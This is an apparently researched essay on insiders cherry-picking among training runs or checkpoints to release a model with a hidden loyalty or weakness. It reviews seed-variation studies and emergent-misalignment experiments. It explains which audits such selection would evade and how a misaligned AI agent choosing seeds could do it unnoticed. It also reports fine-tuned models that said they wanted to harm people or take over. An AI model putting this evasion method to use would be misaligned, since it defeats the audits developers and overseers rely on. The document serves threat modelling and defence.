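# Cherry-picking among training runs as a route to hidden model behaviour

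## What an insider could do by choosing among training runs

An insider at an AI developer might be able to get a harmful model released without tampering with anything, by cherry-picking among training runs. The insider needs many honestly trained versions of the same model. They test each version in private for a behaviour they want and steer the release towards one that has it. The data are clean, the code is the approved code, and the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) are exactly as training produced them. Researchers have measured parts of this scheme, and one group has done something close to it with small statistical models, but no one appears to have published an experiment that carries out the whole scheme on a language model.

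### Training runs and the chance in them

A training run is one complete execution of a training recipe, from starting weights to finished model. The recipe fixes the data, the design of the network and settings such as the size of each update, but it leaves a good deal to chance. Training usually starts from random weights. The data arrive in shuffled batches, and each batch updates the weights left by the previous one, so a different order produces a different sequence of weights. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, the attempts are partly random, so two runs soon learn from different experience.

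Software generates most of these choices from a number called the seed, and a second run with the same seed repeats them. Hardware adds some randomness that the seed doesn't control. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, the totals can differ in their last digits. Thousands of updates can amplify the difference. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI models from covert modification, describes training as non-deterministic for practical purposes and adds that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

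Sibling runs are training runs that use the same recipe and data and differ only in their random choices. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made partway through a run or at its end, so even a single run produces several slightly different models.

Sibling models often get similar scores on standard tests but may still behave differently on other kinds of input. A test score is an average over the test's inputs, so it is evidence only of how a model behaves on those inputs and others from the same source. Suppose that in a bank's records, the applicants with heavy debts are exactly the ones with short credit histories. One model could learn to refuse people with heavy debts and another to refuse people with short histories, and no test drawn from those records would distinguish them. They would disagree only about applicants with one trait but not the other,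 such as someone with heavy debts and a long history. A model's behaviour on inputs like these, which are unlike those in its training and tests, is called out-of-distribution behaviour. The training recipe doesn't determine which rule a run will learn, but the seed may.

Statisticians have a name for a collection of models that a test cannot separate: the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, define it as

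$$\mathcal{R}_{\varepsilon} = \{f : L(f) \leq (1+\varepsilon)L^*\}$$

where $L(f)$ is a model's error on data held back from training and $L^*$ is the error of the best model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, any model whose error is at most one per cent above the best one's counts as equally good. The inequality puts no limit on what the members of the set do elsewhere.

### What has to be true for the scheme to work

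An insider who influences the choice among training runs (the selector) could use an undisclosed check (the private test) to pick a run with a hidden behaviour (the trait). This works only if sibling runs differ in the trait, the private test can recognise it, and the chosen run passes the developer's own evaluations.

An insider who chooses among sibling models can exploit only the differences that arise between them by chance. Researchers have measured such differences in maze-solving agents and in language models, but the insider cannot specify which traits will appear. Loyalty to a particular foreign official seems very unlikely to appear in even one of a hundred honest runs. A broad weakness, or a loyalty that the training itself encourages, is easier to imagine. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives a hypothetical example of such a loyalty,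 in which a badly designed reward accidentally makes a model loyal to the company's chief executive. If only some siblings developed that loyalty, an insider who noticed would only have to choose one that had it.

A trait that appears only in rare circumstances is harder for the insider to notice, because the private test has to create those circumstances for every candidate. The need for a test also gives defenders an opportunity. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that an attacker who wants to know whether implanting a loyalty worked needs some way to detect it, and that defenders might find the same way. Banerjee is discussing deliberate implanting, but an insider who selects among training runs depends on the test even more, because without it they can't tell which candidate to promote.

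Sibling runs that score alike will mostly pass the developer's ordinary quality checks together. Safety checks are separate, and may be easy to pass. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, have recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. However, a selected model has not been trained to conceal its trait. *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a set of models with implanted behaviours for auditors to practise on, reports that these models often readily admitted to the behaviours when asked and had to be trained further to resist. A selector cannot add that training without leaving the honest recipe. They would have to find a run that has the trait and also happens not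 to reveal it, which makes a suitable run rarer.

Chou and colleagues come closest to meeting all three conditions in one experiment. They used four tabular datasets covering credit applicants, criminal defendants and people's incomes, and the trait was the reversal of a decision about one chosen person. For each dataset they trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models and kept those whose error came within a set margin of that of a reference model, the one a good-faith analyst would have picked. Then they counted the people for whom at least one surviving model reversed the reference model's decision. With a margin of one per cent, they could reverse decisions for 12.8 per cent of 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit, 38.4 per cent of 563 defendants, 4.6 per cent of 9,761 people in the income data and 48.5 per cent of 200 German loan applicants. The German figure came from only 26 surviving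 models. The shares fell to 9.3, 22.9, 3.4 and 35.0 per cent respectively when the survivors also had to pass four further checks, including one for discrimination.

This is good evidence that a selector can find, among honestly trained models with similar scores, one that gives the output they want on a chosen point. It is weaker evidence about the effect of seeds, because most of the candidates also differed in model type, settings or data handling, and only 20 refits per model type varied the seed alone. The private test was also trivial, since the selector just asks the model about the person concerned. Chou and colleagues caution that language models may behave differently.

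### The traces that each route leaves

Selection competes with several better-known ways of getting a hidden behaviour into a released model.

| Route | What the insider changes | Where evidence may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data, so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants | The added or altered samples, and records of their origin |
| Weight swap | The whole set of weights, replaced with another model's | A mismatch between the weights in use and the approved ones |
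| Direct weight edit | Some of the numbers in a finished model | A gap between the weights and what the training code produces |
| Deliberate fine-tuning | The weights, through extra training | An unexplained training job, its data, and marks inside the model |
| Selection among honest runs | Only the choice of run | The unreleased siblings, the private test, and the stated reasons for the choice |

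How much of this evidence an investigator would find varies a lot. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular person or organisation and found that monitoring the dataset reliably picked out the poisoned samples. Black-box audits, in which the investigator can only question the finished model, mostly missed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom the model favoured. Other poisoned datasets are harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge given exact details of how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned samples.

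Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums against weight swaps. These are short fingerprints of a file that change if any number in it changes. They are also fairly relaxed about direct edits, arguing that setting weights to zero or adding noise to them leaves obvious traces. But these are crude edits. Chou and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently flexible model, an editor can change one prediction to almost any value while leaving every other scored prediction as it was. Questioning the model would not expose such an edit, but comparing its weights with the output of the original training code would. Fine-tuning can also leave traces. *AuditBench* cites 2025 work by Minder and colleagues, who used simple interpretability techniques (ways of reading a model's internal activity) to recover information about the fine-tuning data.

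These checks can catch a selected model only by detecting the trait itself. Chou and colleagues compare what an auditor would learn at each level of disclosure. Documents and black-box testing expose neither an edit nor a selection. Access to the training data and code exposes the edit, but the selected model passes because anyone who refits it from the disclosed materials gets the same model. An auditor can detect the selection only if the developer registered a search plan beforehand. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, a study of credit-scoring models, also finds that a selected model can pass both kinds of inspection, because it really did come out of a standard pipeline. The analysis assumes that developers avoid outright lies for fear of penalties, but they could still use a vague phrase such as "model search" in the documentation without quite lying.

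The same worry arose earlier in statistics, where reporting only the analyses that give a significant result is called p-hacking. *X Hacking* (Sharma et al., 2024) extended the idea to automated searches that pick, from equally accurate models, one whose decisions come with a convenient explanation.

### Who has the access, and where the runs come from

Choosing among training runs is a normal part of developing a model. Three runs of *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a small Turkish language model, used the same recipe and scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. On a separate check, called the identity gate, the same runs had 46, 30 and 59 failures. Someone choosing on helpfulness alone would therefore have released the run with the most identity-gate failures, even without ill intent. The developers decided to train three seeds per round from then on. A related model, *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), also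 had three seeds for every recipe, and its developers chose seeds and checkpoints by their results on 255 support questions set aside for the purpose.

Large developers accumulate training runs in more places. A sweep is a batch of runs that tries different settings, often at small scale. Post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant, can branch into many variants, each with its own checkpoints. The big pretraining run that comes first costs too much to repeat just to have a spare, so a selector could choose only among that run's checkpoints. A selector at a frontier company would therefore work mostly with post-training branches. These branches share a pretrained ancestor and everything pretraining has settled, so they may offer less variation to choose from than fully separate runs would.

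An insider choosing among training runs needs to see many candidates and have some say over which one goes forward. An engineer who runs a sweep has both, at least when choosing what moves from that sweep to the next stage. A team lead has more say over the choice. Executives have the most say over a release, and Banerjee and Aarne single them out because executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior researchers, because they handle training pipelines and weights directly and attract less attention.

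The insiders who could choose among training runs now include AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that AI was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Senior humans still decide whether to release a model, but picking the best seed from a sweep is a much smaller decision, which agents running experiments could easily make on their own. A misaligned agent could make that choice without taking any part in the release decision.

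### Where current threat models rank it

Banerjee and Aarne give top priority to data poisoning, in both pretraining and post-training. They give other routes lower priority because they expect them to be easier to detect, except for weight swaps, which concern them. They don't list choosing among honest runs as an attack vector, but they do include random seeds among the things a developer might record at each training step, as part of an audit trail for the model's origin.

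In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson describes three plans for defenders. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model, audits the trained model for alignment and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B drops the data record. Plan C also drops the protection against swaps, leaving only the audit. Davidson suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C. These plans don't mention selection among training runs either.

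*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Its abstract does not mention selection among training runs. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, names several forms of poisoning among the attack pathways to study and leaves room for others. The summary also requires that someone intentionally caused the loyalty. Selection is an awkward case under that requirement, because the insider caused the model's release but not the trait itself.

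For a developer with weak controls, the omission seems reasonable, because anyone with this much access has easier options. Davidson thinks the easiest path under Plan C is probably to swap in an unaudited model that the attacker has openly fine-tuned or prompted to be loyal. That takes one training job and gives exactly the behaviour the attacker wants, whereas a selector may go through many runs and find nothing. Chou and colleagues make a similar concession about their own subject, that a dishonest party can simply falsify the outputs where nobody requires disclosure.

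But those options depend on gaps that companies are under pressure to close. An attacker who trains a separate model still has to get it into use, which Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025) treats as the main bottleneck. Banerjee's best guess is that persuading colleagues to use the model would be easier than tampering with stored weights, but that the attacker would need to offer some improvement in capability to persuade them. A selector's model, by contrast, is already one of the official candidates. Under Plan A, its weights match the approved run and its data match the record, so of the three protections only the alignment audit could stop it. Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will have Plan A in place by the time poisoning could do catastrophic harm. If so, selection would become relatively more important around the time a hidden trait could do the most damage.

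## Maze agents that differ only in their random seed

Cherry-picking among training runs only works if runs of the same recipe can behave differently. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) is the clearest small demonstration that they can. The study used reinforcement learning to train more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a maze. Agents trained the same way except for the random seed could be equally good at navigating the maze but go for different objects when the choice of objects changed.

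### How an agent learns the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental examples. One agent learned a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward didn't favour learning one goal over the other. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

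Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, so that it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They say that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, so someone selecting among training runs would seem to have little variation to choose from.

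### A hundred runs of one recipe

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the maze experiment when they reproduced it. The software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent may therefore have gone for the gem only because the line was missing from its image.

They built a simpler version with a five-by-five maze, no dead ends, and lines and gems in pure colours that the shrinking did not alter. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of about 40 hours, so they could repeat the same run hundreds of times.

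Agents within each batch differed only in their seed. The seed determined both the network's starting weights and the mazes the agent trained on, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused a given difference. Every agent was tested on the same 1,000 mazes, none of which had appeared in training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence and preference separately. Competence was the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a particular object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes walks over the other by accident. A trained agent stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted 80 per cent as a full preference.

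Keeping the two measures separate also helps to judge the selection scheme, because a selector needs an agent that is fully competent but pursues a different goal.

### Which colour channel an agent uses

Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Many now preferred the green line, while others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. The earlier agreement between seeds therefore depended partly on the choice of test.

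The proposed explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids and an agent can learn to find it through either. If the agent relies on the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see the green line, so only the gem stands out. An apparent preference for shape or colour may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of grid.

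Further tests mostly supported this. The original backgrounds were unevenly spread across the three colours, which may be why the red line had not divided the agents the same way. With plain black backgrounds and 100 new agents, the red and green results looked much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Agents' choices in that test accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line.

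That leaves much unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which appears only in the red channel, so the agents should have had no choice of channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents still split roughly evenly, and the researchers say they don't know why.

### The odd agents among 512

The largest batch used a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, which gives an agent more ways to learn the same task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 of these agents and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. They recorded competence and preference for every pair, which gave 22 measurements per agent. They then searched for outliers using clustering software, outlier-detection tools and simple sorting.

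Ramanauskas and Şimşek list ten odd agents from this batch, each named after its seed. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Agent-6406 appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the margins were so small that Ramanauskas and Şimşek call this cycle almost surely a statistical artefact.

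Agent-439's preference is much too strong to be due to chance in testing, because the standard error of a preference score over 1,000 mazes is at most 1.6 percentage points. It is much less clear how often the recipe would produce another agent like it. One case in 512 is about 0.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.005 to 1.1 per cent, or from about one run in 20,000 to about one in 90.

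### Finding an oddity and finding a chosen trait

Even that interval probably overstates a selector's chances of finding a run with a chosen behaviour, because it treats Agent-439's preference as something the experimenters had decided to look for beforehand. They searched thousands of measurements for anything unusual, and this preference was one of the things they found.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an agent could be odd in 1,000 ways, each of which appears in one run in 50,000. A batch of 512 agents would then contain about ten oddities (1,000 × 512 ÷ 50,000), nearly all of them different. Each would seem to occur in one run in 512, but someone who had named one in advance would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it in the batch. The real number of possible oddities is unknown, so we can't tell from the maze results how far the true rate for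 Agent-439 falls below one in 512. Training a new batch of the same size, with the criterion fixed beforehand, would give a fair estimate and take about 340 GPU hours.

In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and found that an agent's score could vary widely between plays of the same game. Someone who picks the agent with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that got lucky, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. A selector using a short private test would have the same problem and would need to retest the winner. In robotics, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found a seed that looked unusually bad, completing 19 of 50 trials while the other three completed 27 or 28. But the differences between seeds at each amount of training data were no larger than chance allows, so this is only weak evidence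 that the seed was worse.

A list of ten unrelated oddities is little help to a selector who needs one particular behaviour. A selector who would accept any exploitable weakness is closer to the position of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, but would have to search broadly instead of running one test. The split over the green line is a much easier case. A selector who wanted an agent that preferred the green line could have specified this in advance and probably found one within a few runs, because the training had left that choice open. The number of runs needed therefore depends heavily on whether the training leaves the trait undecided.

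Roboticists already select openly for traits they name in advance. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot controllers in simulation and found that different seeds could produce substantially different behaviour. Some controllers learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but often failed on a real arm. Yin and colleagues therefore trained controllers from several seeds, added random errors to each one's actions, and kept the one that succeeded most often. They report that success in this test correlates well with performance on real hardware. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) calls the field's less systematic version of this practice "cherry-picking".

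This is most of the selector's method, used for a good purpose. But the trait was robustness, which every candidate has to some degree, so the best of even a few runs is likely to be an improvement. A hidden loyalty, however, might be absent from all of them.

Preferring gems is also very different from doing harm. The maze agents had only a few coloured objects to choose between, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek worry that the simplified maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalisations. Their results are good evidence that a seed can determine which object an agent prefers when the reward doesn't, but they don't show whether a seed could produce something as elaborate as sabotage.

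### Seed studies in other settings

No one appears to have repeated the maze experiment with hundreds of new seeds. The closest follow-up is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which trained 298 maze agents on objects of various colours and shapes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. A model with only 57 fitted parameters predicted an agent's preferences fairly well from its training history. This suggests that the training recipe determines much of an agent's preferences and leaves less to chance. But each agent was trained with a single seed, so we can't tell from this study how much of the remaining error came from the seed.

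Stronger evidence of seed effects comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that runs with similar final scores could learn very different conventions for hinting. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues report that their basic agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents from other runs.

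The runs also varied in network design, so the average reflects differences in both design and seed. But Hu and colleagues trained three seeds of each design and report that a basic agent failed to coordinate with any other agent, including those that differed from it only in seed. The effect was much smaller for another model, whose score fell from 23.99 to 20.99 when its partners differed from it only in seed. Hu and colleagues had picked that model because it played well with others, so a typical run might do worse.

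A recent robotics result is closer to the selector's situation, because the standard measure barely differed between seeds. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four seeds of SmolVLA, a pretrained robot model that had learned a task from 200 human demonstrations. Their errors on held-out data differed by about 1 per cent, yet the real arm they controlled started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.04), and a second type of model showed no seed effect beyond chance. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of agents that reason before acting and may abstain, one behavioural measure varied more between seeds than between two reward schemes. That comparison used three seeds per scheme.

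Two other studies found little variation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that five seeds of its driving agents performed about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained an agent with 35 billion parameters three times from the same starting checkpoint, and the three runs succeeded on 47, 48 and 49 per cent of unfamiliar tasks. But these are average success rates, and agents with the same average can still fail in different places. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, found success rates from 26 to 67 per cent across 20 seeds of a small navigation agent. Differences that large would be of little use to a selector, because any routine test would expose them.

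The later work supports the general finding that seeds can change behaviour, but not the figure of one in 500 for rare oddities, because none of these studies trained enough models differing only in their seed to check it.

Developers may be able to shrink the variation itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents were less prone to learn the wrong goal when training concentrated on levels where they fell furthest short of the best achievable result. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, target differences between runs directly. They measure the inconsistency of a training method $\mathcal{A}$ as

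$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\left[D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are agents from two independent runs, $D$ is the difference between their action probabilities in situation $s$, and $\mu$ is the mix of situations that agents trained this way run into. Their method keeps an agent's choices closer to random wherever its two internal estimates of future reward disagree, on the theory that separate runs would disagree there too. On 18 simulated control tasks it cut the differences between runs by up to a factor of a hundred without hurting final performance. But because $\mu$ covers only situations that the agents normally reach, two runs could score as almost identical and still differ in the rare circumstances where a selector would want the trait to appear.

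## Language models trained repeatedly on the same data

Language models trained repeatedly on the same data can differ much as the maze agents do. Researchers have shown this clearly for small models and for skills such as grammar. The studies below of harmful behaviour in large models compare only two to five seeds, too few to show how often chance alone produces a trait worth selecting.

### A hundred copies of BERT

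In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same copy of BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on narrower data. The 100 runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small output layer on top of BERT. Most of the candidates at a large developer would also start from a shared model.

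The 100 models looked interchangeable on 9,815 held-out examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of the answers. All 100 models got the same 526 examples wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that detects reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. On sentences with an added phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager", it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent.

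The 100 models were reasonably consistent on five of the six broad categories in HANS. All of them failed when the shortcut gave the wrong answer about a passive sentence, scoring between 0 and 4 per cent. Someone choosing among them could have picked a model that always confused subject and object, but not one that handled those passives, because none of the 100 did.

McCoy and colleagues think that many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and that small accidents therefore determine which set a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues fits this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts their finding that the 100 models fall into two groups, in separate regions of low error. One group uses sentence structure, while the other relies mostly on which words appear. The seed therefore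 seems to have determined which of the two methods each model learned.

### What the training data leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This idea is closely related to the Rashomon set described earlier, but they also distinguish between gaps in the data and flaws in the data.

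One example of a flaw is a skin-cancer model's reliance on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark the lesions they thought were cancerous. Using the ink was the best way to score well on that data, so every run would probably learn to do it. But when the data favour neither of two rules, different runs can learn different ones, and only cases like this are useful to someone choosing among runs.

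D'Amour and colleagues looked for such gaps with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal how a model reaches its answers. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. The classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

Researchers pretrained five copies of a large version of BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times. They measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation tracked American employment figures. In a test of sentence similarity, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. In a pronoun test it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, even though accuracy on the ordinary pronoun task stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. Accuracy was only weakly related to stereotyping, with rank correlations of 0.21 in the similarity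 test and 0.08 in the pronoun test.

Models with the same pretrained ancestor tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns. This supports the suspicion that post-training branches give a selector less variation to choose from than separate pretraining runs would. However, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, so a model chosen for one odd behaviour may look ordinary on tests of other behaviours, which would help a selector.

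Some apparent differences between siblings are only noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times. For the smaller size, the 15 per cent of seeds that scored best on one set of questions scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on another. The larger size was much less stable, with an estimated standard deviation between runs of 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller. The risk of picking a run that just got lucky, as with the Atari agents, is therefore greatest when the training recipe is stable.

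Models with equal average accuracy can also disagree on individual answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed close to 85 per cent, but any two runs gave different answers to about 5 per cent of the questions on average. For one paraphrase task, the study reports that two models were both right on only 52 per cent of questions. This does not fit its own accuracy scores, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time must both be right on at least 80 per cent of questions.

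### Fifty pretraining runs

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, before any fine-tuning. To see how much the results of pretraining depend on chance, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new models and combined them with five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (individual weights). Every run used the same English text, and the seed set both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

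Most runs developed similarly. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs on four tasks that all the models could do better than chance, and counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. They found only two outliers, both at 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the error that training is meant to reduce. Developers routinely log this error, so both runs would have stood out in ordinary training records.

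They also tracked summary statistics of the weights, such as their size and spread, and used them to divide each run into stages. The two outliers departed from the usual sequence of stages long before their scores dropped. However, the method could not reliably predict a run's final performance until about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete.

These results are reassuring about runs that go badly wrong, but a selector would care more about how often two sound runs give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

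$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as with random guesses among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option about 62 per cent of the time.

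Much of this disagreement may come from small models guessing at questions they can't answer, so it isn't evidence that the 50 models have different characters. Models trained with different seeds also scored very differently on tests of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable. Ten seeds per size would probably miss a behaviour that appears in one run in a hundred. The largest of these models is also more than a thousand times smaller than the largest in the next study.

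### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said it wanted to hurt people or take over the world. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behaviour across many unrelated subjects caused by narrow fine-tuning. It is one of the few traits that researchers have compared across seeds in large models and that would do serious harm if a selector could get a model with it released.

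Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code it wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

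The effect is the control's average score minus the score of the insecure-code model, so a positive number means that insecure code made the model worse. Two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Six showed none, and one had results for only a single seed. The remaining three showed a significant effect with one seed only:

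| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Rough p-value for the gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | 0.07 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures, using standard errors derived from the p-values. Where the study gives only p < 0.001, the calculation assumes that both seeds had the same standard error.

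These results don't show that the seed decided whether the three models became misaligned. An effect can pass the significance threshold with one seed and miss it with another even if the true effects are identical. Llama-3.1-70B missed the usual threshold of 0.05 by 0.001. Evidence that seeds matter would require a significant difference between each model's two effects, and none of the three models clearly shows one. All six effects also point in the same direction.

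The strongest sign of a seed effect comes from a model that Schreiber and Goldstein classify as unaffected. Training on insecure code made Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct slightly worse with one seed (+0.33) and slightly better with the other (−0.37), and the same rough calculation gives p = 0.005 for the gap. But with 11 models to compare, at least one gap this significant would appear by chance about one time in twenty. The gap could also come from the secure-code controls.

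The study is also weak evidence about honest runs, because someone chose insecure code as the training data and a record of the data would show that choice. At most, it could show whether a seed can strengthen or weaken a harmful trait that the data already encourage. But a developer might encourage such a trait by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which training on reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) caused emergent misalignment without any harmful content.

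### Choosing a checkpoint

Someone cherry-picking a model may not need extra runs, because a single run can pass through both aligned and misaligned stages. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse aligned than its control. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task with one seed and all of it with the other. Across the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by that checkpoint.

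Schreiber and Goldstein offer early stopping as a safety measure, since it keeps most of the skill and avoids the misalignment. But the person who picks the checkpoint could also use the result to keep the misalignment. They could release the final DeepSeek model instead of the one from step 8 and justify the choice by its slightly better task score. Both candidates come from one run, so there would be no unreleased models from other runs to explain.

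An early checkpoint can also be less safe than it looks. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the early checkpoints with adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad behaviour. The DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint resisted these prompts about as well as its secure-code control, but the Qwen3-235B checkpoint behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. A checkpoint that seems aligned on ordinary questions but misbehaves under particular prompts is close to what a selector would want.

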